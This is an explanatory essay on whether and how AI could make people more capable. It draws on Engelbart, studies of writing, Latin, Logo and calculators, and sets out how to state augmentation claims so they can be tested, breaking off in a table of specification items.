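# How AI could improve human thinking, and how to specify and test proposals that it will

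## What it means for AI to make people more capable

Intelligence augmentation means using technology to increase what people can understand, decide or solve, rather than having a machine do it without them. Long before present AI systems, writing, written numerals and the slide rule let people work out things they could not have worked out in their heads. Since the 1950s, engineers and psychologists have asked whether computers could do the same on a larger scale, and some AI developers now promise intelligence augmentation to the general public. A "more capable person" can mean someone who does better with a machine at hand, someone who has learned something from a machine, one half of a team that outperforms either member alone, or someone whose mind works better in general. Evidence for one of these is often not evidence for another.

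### Engelbart's programme

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, gave an early and still influential definition in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962). He defined augmenting intellect as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it well enough for their needs, and find solutions. He counted six results as increased capability: quicker understanding, better understanding, a useful grasp of situations that were previously too complex, quicker solutions, better solutions, and solutions to problems that had seemed insoluble. The list covers both a clerk who finishes the same letter in half the time and a biologist who solves a problem that no one else could. Engelbart had in mind the professional problems of diplomats, executives, scientists, lawyers and designers, lasting anything from twenty minutes to twenty years. He wanted to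 change a whole way of working, and excluded "isolated clever tricks that help in particular situations".

Engelbart's unit of study was a person together with four things he called augmentation means. Artifacts are physical objects, including tools for handling symbols, such as pencils and computers. Language covers the concepts into which people divide the world and the symbols they attach to those concepts. Methodology is people's procedures and strategies for organising their work. Training makes them skilled enough to use the other three effectively. Engelbart abbreviated the combination to H-LAM/T, for a human using language, artifacts and methodology in which he is trained.

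Writing an office memo shows how the parts fit together. The writer plans it, works out the content, composes the text, produces a copy and distributes it. If the memo is only a paragraph, the writer can do the first three steps in their head. For a long memo, the writer needs paper at every step and what Engelbart called an executive capability, the habit or judgment needed to choose the right step at the right moment.

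Engelbart then imagined adding one new artifact, a typewriter with a pen-like reader that would copy any line the writer swept it across. The direct gain is small, since the machine only saves retyping. But once rearranging a draft takes little effort, the writer can put thoughts down in any order and sort them later. That makes more elaborate files and procedures worth keeping, and those let the writer follow more complicated lines of thought. Engelbart expected most of the benefit to come from this chain of adjustments. If he was right, a trial in which people use a new tool for an afternoon without changing their habits will miss much of what the tool could do. But a proposer could also use this reasoning to explain away any poor result, by saying that people need more time to adapt.

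Engelbart did not aim to increase people's native intelligence. He and his colleagues had joked about building an "intelligence amplifier", and he first rejected the phrase because he hoped only to match existing human intelligence better to the problems it faced. He later accepted it in a restricted sense, in which the amplified intelligence belongs to the whole system of person, language, tools and methods. Engelbart (1963), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, repeated that the term did not imply trying to increase native intelligence. He saw little need to do so. In the 1962 report he judged it unlikely that intelligence was what limited people's effectiveness, and he saw no particular reason why better tools and methods should not bring gains comparable to those in personal travel since the days of horses and sailing ships.

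The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf had argued that a culture's language limits its view of the world. Engelbart added the hypothesis that how people physically move symbols around outside their heads affects both their language and their capacity for effective thinking. To support this, he made symbol handling harder by fastening a pencil to a brick, since making it easier would have required a machine that did not exist. *Augmenting Human Intellect* reports that the sentence "Augmentation is fundamentally a matter of organization" took 7 seconds to write on a typewriter, 20 seconds in ordinary handwriting and 65 seconds with the brick. Writing larger cut the brick time to 42 seconds.

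Handwriting with the brick took a little more than three times as long, or about twice as long if the writer used large, sprawling letters. Engelbart reasoned that people who had to write this way would do fewer calculations, set down fewer long arguments and experiment less with new ideas, and that their commerce and government would have developed differently. That seems plausible, but the demonstration didn't measure it. He timed one handwritten sentence, by a writer with no practice at using the brick, and claimed only "a little intuitive substantiation" for the hypothesis. Showing that a faster operation makes someone a better thinker is the hard part of any such claim, including those people now make about AI.

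Engelbart proposed to augment computer programmers first and gave nine reasons. Several were about how easy it would be to run experiments. A programmer can solve many realistic problems alone and without much reference material, and programs have an unambiguous form that a computer can process. Programmers also already knew how to work with computers, so the new methods would seem less strange to them. The two most important reasons are that programming has an unusually firm test of success, "Does it actually work?", while diplomacy and management have no equally clear test, and that better programmers could build better tools for themselves. Each gain would then help produce the next, which Engelbart called regenerative feedback.

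His plan for measuring progress was looser than the choice of programmers might suggest. He had once favoured controlled experiments with specially trained subjects, careful monitoring and record-keeping. By 1962 he recommended only enough formal method to tell when effectiveness had improved and to rank competing innovations. Beyond that, he would let a group of four to six people work on improving their own programming. He expected any progress they made to be clear without a carefully worded criterion or sophisticated measurement. But people who design a tool and use it every day may not be the best judges of whether it has made them more effective.

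### Amplification and symbiosis

The phrase that Engelbart hesitated over came from the British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby. Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, treated intelligence as basically the ability to select the right option from many. A steam engine amplifies power because a small effort at its controls directs a much larger supply, and Ashby wanted a machine that would amplify selection in the same way. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence Amplification*, an encyclopedia entry based on his work, uses chess as an example. If a programmer lists every good move in advance, the program can play no better than the programmer, but a program that examines more alternatives and learns from its successes and failures can surpass its designer.

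In "Man-Computer Symbiosis" (1960), the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider described a partnership in which people would set goals, form hypotheses and judge results, while computers would do the routine work that prepares the way for insights and decisions. He hoped that together they would think as no human brain had ever thought.

None of the three set out to raise the ability a person is born with, but they differ over where the improvement occurs. The chess example shows why this matters, since writing a world-class chess program does not make the programmer better at chess. Something has been amplified in Ashby's sense, but whether the *person* has become more capable depends on what he or she can now do, and on whether he or she still has a part in doing it.

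### What developers promise now

The most sweeping current version is Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a short text dated 30 July 2025 and signed by the company's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. It promises everyone an AI system that will help them achieve their goals, create what they want to see in the world, be better friends and "grow to become the person you aspire to be". Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human ability across most intellectual work, though Meta does not define the word. Zuckerberg expects the system to know its users deeply and to reach them largely through devices such as glasses, which would see and hear what they do and interact with them all day. He contrasts this with a view he attributes to others in the industry, in which a central superintelligence automates all valuable work and humanity lives on a share of the output.

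That contrast is close to the one in the definition of intelligence augmentation, and in that respect Meta follows Engelbart. But Zuckerberg makes two different kinds of promise in one sentence. One is help in reaching a goal. Glasses that prompt each step can provide this, but the wearer may be no more capable than before once the glasses come off. The other is growth into a better friend, which is a change in the person and should be visible even when nobody is wearing the glasses. Zuckerberg also argues that two hundred years ago 90% of people farmed to survive, and that technology has since freed them for other pursuits. Freed time is a third kind of benefit. A washing machine saves time without improving anyone's ability to understand or decide anything. AI could be worth having for that benefit alone, but a proposal that rests on it should be explicit about it.

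Other proposals are narrower. The research organisation Forethought has published design sketches for specific AI tools that would help people reason and make decisions. Sorting either kind of claim requires a few concepts from psychology and education, most of which predate current AI systems.

### Offloading

Offloading means handing part of one's mental work to something outside the head, such as paper, a calculator or an AI system. A shopping list is an everyday example. Nielsen (2015), in slides for a discussion of Engelbart's report, gave the example of multiplying 427 by 784, which is hard for an unaided person but easy with pencil and paper. It is odd that such simple materials make so much difference.

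To multiply 427 by 784 on paper, a person multiplies 427 by 4, by 80 and by 700, writes down 1,708, 34,160 and 298,900, and adds them to get 334,768. A schoolchild can do each step, but most people can't do the whole calculation in their heads because they have to remember the first two results while working out the third. Writing the results down means they don't have to. A calculator also does the arithmetic, so the person only has to decide which numbers to multiply. An AI system can make that decision too if it is given the problem in words.

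All three are forms of offloading, but they leave the person with less and less to do, and so with less practice. Whether that is a loss depends on what the person does with the effort saved and whether anyone will need the skill that is no longer used.

### Effects with a technology and effects of it

A distinction from educational psychology separates the two halves of Zuckerberg's sentence. In *Partners in Cognition* (1991), Salomon, Perkins and Globerson distinguished effects *with* a technology, which occur while a person works with it, from effects *of* it, which are the consequences for the person's thinking when they later work without it. *Novel Constructivist Learning Environments and Novel Technologies* gives the example of a pianist who practises with a metronome. Her better timing while it ticks is an effect *with* the metronome, and any improvement that remains when it is switched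 off after some weeks of practice is an effect *of* it.

Effects with a technology and effects of it can differ in either direction. A pianist who relies on a metronome may play beautifully with it but drift as badly as ever without it, or worse than before, in which case the effect of the metronome is negative. Practising with a metronome can also be uncomfortable enough that the playing sounds worse during the exercise but better a month later. Effects with a technology show up in assisted performance, which is how well a person does a task while using the tool. Effects of it show up in unassisted performance, which is how well the person does the task without the tool.

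Salomon and colleagues argued that both depend on the user's "mindful engagement", meaning that the person thinks actively about the work instead of just going along with the machine. If two drivers use the same navigation system for a year, and one obeys every instruction while the other compares the route with the streets, we would expect only the second to know the town. On this view, a tool has no fixed effect on its users, so a proposal has to describe how people will use the tool as well as what it can do.

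A technology can improve what people do while they use it (effects with the technology) and what they can do later without it (effects of the technology). Both count as real improvement. Perkins (1993) concentrated on effects with a technology because he started from the idea of distributed intelligence, according to which human thinking already extends over other people, written symbols and physical objects. An accountant who needs paper, for example, is no less capable for needing it. Effects of a technology matter for practical reasons. Tools fail or are missing when someone needs them, and a person who must judge whether an AI system's answer is right needs some knowledge that did not come from that answer. Which kind of effect a proposal should aim at depends on whether the tool will be there when it matters and on who will check its output.

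### Transfer, skills and basic abilities

An improvement that lasts after the tool is removed may still be limited to the tasks a person practised. Improvement on other tasks is called transfer. Near transfer is to similar tasks, as when someone who can drive a car quickly learns to drive a van. Far transfer is to dissimilar tasks, and someone who takes up chess to get better at mathematics is hoping for it. Advertisements for thinking tools often rely on far transfer, while their evidence, if they have any, concerns near transfer.

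A related distinction is between improving a skill and improving a basic cognitive ability. A skill is a learned ability to do a particular kind of task, such as arithmetic or reading X-rays. Basic cognitive abilities are general mental capacities on which many skills depend, such as attention and working memory, which is the capacity to hold a few items in mind for some seconds while doing something with them. A waiter who learns to take orders for a table of eight without a notepad may have picked up a trick, such as linking each dish to a seat. That is a skill, and it will not help him follow spoken directions across an unfamiliar city. If his working memory had grown, he would also find it easier to follow the directions and to multiply 427 by 784 in his head. Testing him on something he has not practised would therefore show which had improved.

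Engelbart drew a similar distinction using a different rule. He called a human capability basic if the designer of a system could not usefully change it by any means under consideration. How far a finger can extend is basic in this sense, but its strength, speed and coordination are not, because exercise improves them. What counts as basic therefore depends on the means a project allows, and he noted that some projects might allow years of special training or even drugs. It is an empirical question whether any use of AI changes a general ability, or whether all of the benefit comes through skills, knowledge and help during the task.

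### Five mechanisms

These concepts let us distinguish five ways AI might make people more capable. The five differ in what the AI system does and where to look for the gain.

| Mechanism | How it would work | Where the gain should appear |
|---|---|---|
| Handing over work | A person gives part of a task to an AI system and spends the effort on the rest | In performance with the system present |
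| Teaching | An AI system explains, sets exercises and corrects mistakes until the person has learned something | In performance with the system absent |
| New concepts | People take from an AI system an idea, a category or a way of picturing a problem, and go on to think with it | With the system absent, and possibly in people who never used it |
| Joint work | A person and an AI system each contribute to one decision or product | In results better than either would reach alone |
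| Raising general ability | Something done with AI strengthens a basic cognitive ability, such as working memory | In unpractised, dissimilar tasks, with the system absent |

Engelbart's copying typewriter belongs mainly in the first row. The best-known statement of the third is Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen's essay on using AI to augment human intelligence. Licklider's symbiosis belongs in the fourth, and some AI safety researchers pursue a version of that row which they call cyborgism. The fifth is what a layperson would most naturally understand by "making people more intelligent", but Engelbart said he did not mean this.

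A single product can work in several of these ways at once, or in different ways for different people. A law student who asks a chatbot to summarise a judgment has handed over work. If she writes her own summary and asks the chatbot to find the mistakes, it is teaching her, provided she reads the corrections and can do better next time. If she and the chatbot together produce a more accurate summary than either would alone, that is joint work, and she may have learned nothing. A survey in which students report that the chatbot "helps them think" would count all three as the same success.

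## The objection that such claims are too vague, and how it applied to earlier technologies

Suppose a company says that its chatbot "helps people think", and an office uses it for a year. If staff write reports faster, the company can point to speed. If the reports take just as long to write but run to more pages, it can point to depth. If nothing changes, it can say that staff need more time to adapt, and if the reports get worse, it can say that staff may have become more creative in ways that reports don't show. Since no result would count against the claim, a good result isn't evidence for it either.

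A claim can avoid failure in this way because it leaves something out. If the ability is not stated, supporters can pick one after they have seen the results. If the mechanism is not stated, nobody can tell whether a poor result counts against the idea or only against one version of the product, or what to change next. If the comparison is not stated, the tool gets credit for improvements that would have happened anyway, since most people get better at a job over a year. A foundation with money for one project, or a teacher with one free hour a week, cannot use such claims to choose between two options.

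A product may still work even if the claim made for it is too vague. Sailors ate citrus fruit for scurvy long before anyone had heard of vitamin C. But somebody had to notice that the sailors who ate it recovered and the others did not, which meant looking at scurvy specifically rather than the crew's general health.

### Who has made the objection

Much of the recent argument concerns software sold as "tools for thought". The phrase can cover anything that extends thinking, from maps to the scientific method, but Appleton observed in *Tools for Thought as Cultural Practices, not Computational Objects* that investors and start-ups now use it for a class of note-taking apps. Users of these apps write notes, link them, explore the links and expect a kind of wisdom to emerge.

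In *'Tools For Thought' Failure* (2024), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argued that the tools-for-thought movement had largely failed because users do a lot of work for the tools and get little thought back. They have to file notes, repair dead links, fix spelling and update old entries, while the software does nothing unprompted. Gwern knows this work from building and maintaining a large personal website for some fifteen years. For most people, he thought, the result is about as useful as itemised grocery receipts from five years ago.

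Gwern made an exception for people like Niklas Luhmann, the German sociologist who wrote from an enormous file of linked index cards called a Zettelkasten. Someone who publishes a dozen papers a year may need a reference decades after filing it, so the effort can be worthwhile. Gwern supports this with experience and argument but no measurements. Still, his claim is better than the ones in the advertisements because it specifies who benefits and how. One could test it by comparing the hours a prolific writer spends on the file with the hours it saves.

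Gwern's remedy was to rebuild such systems around AI that does as much of the work as possible. The AI would find connections and propose corrections, and the user would approve them in batches. That may well save time, but the benefit would be less work rather than better thinking, and the approach needs testing as much as the note-taking apps did.

Gwern has also suggested that anyone who wants an AI assistant imagine hiring a person to work remotely instead. Someone with no valuable work to send that person probably has none to send an AI system either. This test works best for errands such as copyediting a draft and is less useful for judging a tutor. It also ignores price, since a job that isn't worth a human wage may still be worth giving to a machine that does it in seconds for almost nothing.

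In *Human Bottlenecks*, Borretti asks the same kind of question about AI tutors, assistants and note tools. He proposes taking one day at work and asking "what exact actions" an AI looking over one's shoulder could have taken to make a difference. For example, he says that most people who ask for an AI that writes flashcards don't use flashcards, and that those who do would gain little from it. Borretti also thinks that most people are held back by motivation, knowledge and intelligence, which outside help can't change much. His evidence is largely his own experience of managing attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, where to-do lists and timers helped up to a point and medication then helped where they could not. The question about a day at work is useful even if he is wrong about this.

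People who build these tools have made the complaint too. Andy Matuschak, a designer who works on software for learning and memory, wrote in *Ratcheting progress in tools for thought* that tools for thought were not yet a meaningful field, because projects rarely produced general knowledge that the next project could use. When he looked for research on outline-based text editors, which many of his readers love, he was shocked at how little he found on whether they affect how people write or think. Academic researchers are in a similar position. In *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI*, a summary of a workshop of 56 researchers, designers and other participants, Tankelevitch, Kittur and colleagues (2025) were still asking what "critical thinking", "creativity", "agency" and "learning" mean, how to measure them, and how prolonged use of AI affects people's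 ability to reason without it.

Different definitions can lead to opposite verdicts on the same product. Engelbart would have called a doctor augmented if a computer helped her make better diagnoses. In *AI as IA*, Erler and Müller (2025) reserve "enhancement" for technology that truly alters a person's functioning, and they suspect that most near-term AI decision aids would not qualify. *15 Years of Augmented Human(s) Research* (2026), a review of the field, recommends that its researchers return to the question of what augmentation is.

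Critics can also benefit from vagueness. *HIA and X-risk part 2*, an essay on possible harms of human intelligence amplification, leaves that term "fairly undefined" and acknowledges that critics can therefore object by describing some harmful form of amplification, while defenders can answer that it would be good if done in a particular way. Both may be right, in which case they don't disagree. Industry claims can be vague in the same way. *Data Leverage Short Posts* notes that AI companies often say they want to augment people rather than replace them, but finds little evidence that this has led to firm commitments about how. This matters to workers because a tool that assists a worker also records how she does the job, and her employer or the AI company can use the records to train the system that replaces her.

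A computer simulation shows why such claims need a mechanism. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, simulated people who relied on an AI system to different degrees and lost skill as they did so. In the basic model, a person and AI together never did better than the better of the two alone, even when Di Santi and Florida turned off the loss of skill. A joint gain became possible only after they added a term that let the person's remaining skill contribute to the result. These results follow from the model's assumptions, so they aren't evidence about real people. But anyone who claims that people and AI will do better together is assuming that some such term exists, and should say what it is.

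### The reply that invention cannot be specified in advance

The best answer to this objection comes from Matuschak and Nielsen (2019), who try to invent new tools themselves. They argue that a transformative tool lets people think what they could not think before, so the more it succeeds, the harder it is to describe beforehand in the old terms. For example, a list of expected benefits drawn up when writing was invented would have left out history, mathematics and the novel.

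Matuschak says in *Ratcheting progress* that designers often can't identify the right questions until they have seen a system in use. He and Nielsen had built Quantum Country, an online introduction to quantum computing with quizzes embedded in the text, to help readers remember what they read. When they interviewed readers, they found that returning for regular reviews had made some of them think of themselves as "doing quantum computing", which nobody had intended. In *Tools for thought*, Matuschak (2021) also argues that inventing such tools is closer to design than to natural science and has no formulas. He quotes the computer scientist Alan Kay, who preferred to measure progress in "Sistine-Chapel-Ceilings/lifetime" instead of tests passed per year. Matuschak's *Tools for thought should be evaluated* describes the aim as helping people do more of what they find most meaningful, and treats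 all other measures as stand-ins for that.

A rule that funded only work with a specified outcome would have rejected some of the best work in computing. But writing is a weaker example than it looks. The oldest known tablets from Uruk, in present-day Iraq, are mostly records of grain, animals, rations and labour. An official there could not have foreseen Herodotus's *Histories*, but he could have said what the marks were for and checked whether a tablet matched the contents of the storehouse. The uses that nobody could have specified came later, over many centuries, and built on this one. Bernstein, in *How can we develop transformative tools for thought?*, says that language and writing are the wrong standard for new tools and suggests aiming for something as transformative as bookkeeping, but writing itself seems to have begun as bookkeeping.

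People also choose writing as their example because it worked. Project Xanadu, Ted Nelson's plan for a worldwide system of linked documents, was one of the most ambitious projects in computing and was also hard to describe to outsiders. In *Project Xanadu*, Gwern blames its failure on a lack of repeated redesign, practicality and meaningful uses. If the reply defends Xanadu as well as it defends writing, it doesn't help a funder tell them apart.

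Matuschak and Nielsen's own work is the best evidence that ambitious projects can include modest, testable claims. The first essay in Quantum Country contains 112 questions, which readers answer as they read and again at growing intervals. To test whether the later reviews mattered, Matuschak and Nielsen withheld eight of the questions from one group of readers for two weeks and let another group review them as normal.

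| Group | Readers | Correct at first reading | Correct at the end of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal reviews | 16 | 89% | 96% |
| Reviews delayed | 25 | 91% | 87% |

Because there were so few readers, each of these figures has a margin of error of between 3 and 5 percentage points, but the ranges for the two final scores don't overlap. The real difference may be larger, because the delayed group kept reviewing other questions on related material. The trial supports only a claim about memory for eight facts over two weeks. It doesn't show whether people who remember more of the essay can do more with quantum computing, and Matuschak and Nielsen say they don't yet have a good model of what readers are learning.

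There is a good case for funding exploratory work as exploration. An inventor can say what she will build, who will use it for something that matters to them, and what she hopes to learn, without promising a particular benefit. But she can't also sell a benefit that she says is impossible to specify. If she tells schools that the tool makes children better thinkers, it is fair to ask which kind of thinking it improves and compared with whom.

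### Writing

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells a story in which the Egyptian god Theuth offers his invention, writing, to King Thamus and promises that it will improve the Egyptians' memory and wisdom. Thamus answers that it will do the opposite. He says people will trust marks on a page and stop practising their memory, and they will seem wise because they have read a great deal without being taught. In the translation printed by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he calls writing an elixir "not of memory, but of reminding".

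Thamus makes a more precise claim than Theuth, although people usually quote the passage to make fun of those who fear new technology. He names the ability that writing would weaken, remembering without the text, and the mechanism, lack of practice. He also distinguishes assisted from unassisted performance, which Theuth does not, but neither of them proposes a test.

Twentieth-century scholars made a much larger claim for writing. Jack Goody and Ian Watt argued in 1963 that alphabetic literacy had helped bring about logic, history and critical thought in ancient Greece. The Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria seemed to have evidence of such an effect in individuals. In Central Asia in the early 1930s, he told villagers that all bears in the far north, where there is snow, are white, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north. He asked what colour the bears were there. People without schooling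 often refused to draw the conclusion, saying that they had never been there and could speak only of what they had seen. Those with some education answered easily. But the educated villagers had learned to read at school or on courses, where they had also learned to answer odd questions from strangers, so Luria could not tell which skill had made the difference.

Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole found a place where they could separate them, and reported the results in *The Psychology of Literacy* (1981). The Vai people of Liberia have their own script, which they invented in the nineteenth century and which has a sign for each syllable. People learned it from a friend or relative, outside school, and used it for letters, accounts and family records. Other Vai had learned to read the Qur'an in Arabic or English at Western-style schools, and many could not read at all. Scribner and Cole compared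 these groups by giving hundreds of adults tests of sorting, memory, logic and language.

Schooling in English raised scores on many of the tests, most reliably where people had to explain their answers. Literacy in the Vai script alone brought no general advantage in abstract thinking or logic, but its readers did better at a few tasks that resembled something they did when reading or writing. They were better at understanding spoken sentences broken into syllables, which is how the script represents them. They explained a board game more clearly to someone who had not seen it, much as a letter writer has to explain things to someone far away. People who had memorised the Qur'an by adding a piece at a time were better at recalling a list that grew by one word each round.

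This is strong evidence against the idea that learning to read and write, by itself, makes a person more logical. It bears much less on Goody and Watt's historical argument, because the Vai script had no large body of books, law or science written in it, and Scribner and Cole tested one person at a time. Much of what writing does for a society comes from records that people who never met can consult and correct, and a logic puzzle given to one reader would not measure that.

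### Latin

By the nineteenth century, few pupils needed to read Latin for their work. Its defenders argued instead that it trained the mind, as exercise trains a muscle, so pupils who mastered its grammar would reason better about anything. Psychologists call this the doctrine of formal discipline, and the makers of brain-training games have since made a very similar claim for their products.

The American psychologist William James tested the idea on his own memory and reported the result in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). He learned 158 lines of a poem by Victor Hugo in about 132 minutes, spread over several days. He then spent 38 days memorising the first book of *Paradise Lost*, after which the next 158 lines of the Hugo poem took him about 151 minutes. James said he had been tired, and one person is a small sample, but his memory should have improved if it worked like a muscle.

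Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth ran the best-known experiments in 1901, in which people practised one simple task and then tried a slightly different one. Subjects estimated the areas of small paper rectangles until they were much more accurate, then judged other shapes and larger sizes. By Thorndike's later account, they improved roughly a third to a half as much on the new shapes and sizes as on the rectangles. People who learned to judge lines of about an inch got no better at judging lines of six to twelve inches. Although the experiments had few subjects and no comparison group, the partial transfer they found was too small to support the doctrine. Thorndike and Woodworth did not test Latin, but if practice with small rectangles carries over so incompletely to large ones, it is hard to see how Latin verbs could improve a person's judgment in business. Thorndike concluded that training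 carries over only to the extent that two tasks share elements.

In 1924, Thorndike tested directly whether school subjects improve general reasoning. He gave 8,564 American high-school pupils a reasoning test twice, a year apart, and compared the gains of those who had studied different subjects in between. Latin made very little difference. Pupils who took it scored well, but they had scored well before they started. He suggested that certain subjects only appear to produce good thinkers because good thinkers tend to choose them. Testimonials from early users of an AI tool have the same problem, since those users may already have been good thinkers.

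Narrower claims for Latin held up better. Thorndike and his colleague Ruger found in 1923 that a year of Latin helped pupils with English words of Latin origin. Another common claim is that Latin helps people learn modern languages. Ludwig Haag and Elsbeth Stern (2003) compared German university students who were starting Spanish after learning either Latin or French at school. Those who had learned French made fewer grammatical mistakes. Latin might well have looked useful compared with no second language, but a school deciding what to teach has to compare it with whatever else would fill the hours.

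### Children's programming in Logo

Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT, helped create the programming language Logo in the late 1960s. Children combined commands such as FORWARD 50 and RIGHT 90 to make drawings with a "turtle", a small robot or a pointer on a screen. In *Mindstorms* (1980), Papert argued that a child who teaches a computer to do something has to think about how she would do it herself, and that she learns to break a problem into parts and to treat a mistake as a bug she can find and fix. He hoped computers would give children a place to pick up mathematics much as children in France pick up French.

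Roy Pea and Midian Kurland, at Bank Street College of Education in New York, asked how programming was supposed to improve children's thinking. They chose to test planning, because programmers plan and children who program might therefore become better at it. They compared children of about eight to twelve who had done roughly 30 hours of Logo over a school year with others of the same ages who had done none. Each child had to put a list of classroom chores, such as watering the plants and wiping the tables, in an order that required as little walking as possible. The programmers planned no better than the others. In a second study, Pea and Kurland made the planning task more like programming and still found no difference. They also found that many of the children understood Logo poorly, so the results may apply only to children with a little programming experience.

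Papert replied in 1987 by accusing researchers of "technocentrism", treating a technology as if it acted on children directly, like a drug. He said that asking what Logo does to thinking is like asking whether wood makes good houses, because the answer depends on the builders, the design and the other materials. He had in mind a change in culture, which he thought an experiment couldn't study if it added an hour of Logo to a classroom and held everything else constant.

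He had a point, and it agrees with what Salomon and colleagues said about mindful engagement. But the comparison with wood doesn't answer the objection that the claims in *Mindstorms* are too vague. An architect can say which designs will stand up. If Papert believed that Logo works only in a certain kind of classroom, he could have described that classroom well enough for someone else to set one up and test the claim. Without such a description, any disappointing result can be blamed on the school's culture.

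David Klahr and Sharon Carver published a more useful response in 1988. They took one skill from Papert's list, finding and fixing mistakes, and wrote out its steps in enough detail to run as a computer model. A child compares what the program did with what it should have done, describes the difference, guesses what kind of bug would cause it, works out where in the program such a bug is likely to be, and checks there before rereading every line. Klahr and Carver then taught those steps to children aged eight to eleven who were learning Logo. Afterwards they gave the children written directions for tasks such as arranging objects or following a route. Each set of directions contained an error and came with the result it should have produced. The children had become better at finding the error and searched in a more focused way.

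Papert had expected students to develop the skill through programming, whereas Klahr and Carver taught it explicitly and tested it on tasks that used the same steps. Their result supports a narrower claim than Papert's, but teachers can act on it.

Ronny Scherer, Fazilat Siddiq and Bárbara Sánchez Viveros (2019) later combined 105 studies of learning to program in various languages. On average, people who learned to program scored about half a standard deviation higher than comparison groups, which would put an average learner at roughly the 69th percentile of people who had not learned. The advantage was 0.75 standard deviations on tests of programming and 0.47 on tests of other abilities. Among those other abilities, it was fairly large for creative thinking and mathematics, smaller for reasoning, and close to zero for literacy.

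That result supports Papert more than Pea and Kurland's does, but it doesn't fully vindicate him. The advantage shrank when the comparison group had also received some kind of teaching, and an average over so many courses doesn't show which of them worked or why. Some of the courses had deliberately taught the tested skills, as Klahr and Carver did.

### Calculators

Critics of calculators made stronger predictions than supporters did. As prices fell in the 1970s, many parents and teachers expected children who used calculators to forget how to do arithmetic. Many mathematics educators instead expected that spending less time on long division would leave more time for solving problems, and in 1980 the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics recommended calculators at all grade levels. It was at least clear what to measure, since researchers could test the same pupils with and without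 a calculator.

Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart (1986) combined 79 studies. Pupils who could use calculators in the test did better at both arithmetic and problem solving. On pencil-and-paper tests, pupils of average ability in most grades did slightly better if they had used calculators in lessons alongside ordinary teaching than if they had not. The exception was the fourth grade (ages nine to ten), where sustained use seemed to hold back basic skills. Aimee Ellington (2003) combined 54 studies and found clear gains when pupils used calculators in both lessons and tests. When the test excluded calculators, the results were mixed, but overall, using them in lessons had not held pupils back.

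So the general prediction of decline was wrong, though the fourth-grade result gives some support to a narrower version of it. But in most of these studies pupils kept learning to calculate by hand. The results show that calculators do little harm when schools add them to arithmetic lessons. They don't show what would happen if a school dropped the lessons because pupils had calculators. Some people now propose something closer to this for AI and essay writing.

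### Krakauer's distinction

David Krakauer, who studies complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, has proposed a way to predict which tools will weaken their users. He divides cognitive artifacts (objects that store, display or process information for us) into complementary and competitive ones. In an article published by IEET, the philosopher John Danaher thought Krakauer's definitions imprecise and supplied his own. A complementary artifact improves performance and, once mastered, leaves the user with a mental equivalent that works nearly as well. A competitive artifact improves performance only while the user has it, and may leave the user worse than before when it is gone.

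Krakauer's examples are the abacus and the calculator. Skilled abacus users can calculate quickly without an abacus by picturing the beads, because the beads show the steps of the method. A calculator hides its steps, so its user has nothing to picture. Krakauer groups navigation apps and recommendation systems with the calculator, and worries that they will leave people less able to find their way or choose for themselves.

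Danaher thinks Krakauer's distinction captures something real but is too simple, and he suspects that artifacts lie along a spectrum. He also notices that Krakauer's good examples all resemble training wheels, which are useful because people eventually take them off. A notepad and pen have no obvious place in Krakauer's scheme. They help Danaher think better without replacing his thinking, but he never expects to do without them.

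His larger objection draws on the cognitive scientist Donald Norman, who argued in 1991 that artifacts change what the mind has to do, rather than amplifying or replacing it. A person with a to-do list no longer searches her memory, but she has to write the list, keep it and remember to look at it. Testing her memory without the list would show a loss but miss whatever she did with the freed attention. The novelist R. Scott Bakker went further and said that we can't use Krakauer's distinction to judge which tools are good for us, because nobody knows how AI will change the tasks people face. Danaher doesn't accept that either. He argues that writing turned out well, but that this doesn't guarantee AI will, and that if machines come to do every mental task better than people, there may be no better use for the freed attention.

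Calculators are Krakauer's standard example of a competitive artifact, yet research found that average pupils who used them in lessons were mostly no worse at arithmetic without them, and sometimes a little better. The same device could presumably do harm in a class that had stopped teaching arithmetic. Its effect on pupils' skills depends on what the lesson makes them do, so dividing tools into two types by their design can't show whether they help or harm. *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (2025), which also discusses the abacus and the calculator, avoids part of this problem by classifying relationships between artifacts and mental work according to whether they enhance, replace or displace it, but someone still has to check what people can do afterwards.

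### Which claims survived, and what a short trial would miss

| Technology | General claim | Narrower claim with evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Literacy makes people more logical | Readers of a script get better at tasks that resemble their own reading and writing |
| Latin | Latin trains the mind for any subject | It helps with English words of Latin origin |
| Logo | Programming teaches children how to think | Children who learn a method of finding errors in programs can find errors in other instructions |
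| Calculators | Calculators destroy arithmetic | Sustained use may hold back basic skills at about nine or ten |

The surviving claims are less exciting than the originals, and most of them fit Thorndike's rule that training on one task carries over to another when the two share elements. The average for programming is the main reason to think his rule may be too strict. In every row, researchers made progress only when someone chose an ability and found a suitable comparison group.

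Short trials would still have missed many of the later benefits. In a six-week test of writing in Uruk, trainee scribes would probably have done worse than colleagues who counted aloud, because they were still learning the signs. The large benefits needed many readers and a store of texts, and they went to later generations. Calculators eventually let schools drop logarithm tables and set problems with awkward, realistic numbers, but only after somebody had rewritten the textbooks. Logo's descendants include Scratch, the programming language in which millions of children now make games and animations, a result that no 1984 test of how nine-year-olds plan chores could have detected.

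Losses can also take time to appear. Pupils who use a calculator for a week will not forget how to multiply, and the fourth-grade problem appeared with sustained use. Someone who expects a slow benefit from AI therefore has a good reason to ask for a longer trial, but has to accept that it may show slow damage instead.

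## Stating the claim so that a test could refute it

Suppose a tax firm is about to buy an AI program that checks tax returns, because one partner says it will "make our trainees better at tax". Her claim is so vague that she could defend it whatever happened. Before a test could refute it, she would have to specify eight things.

| Item | Vague version | Usable version |
|---|---|---|
| Who improves | Our staff | Trainee tax advisers in their first year |
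| On which tasks | Tax work | Finding the error in a small business's tax return, or recognising that there is none |
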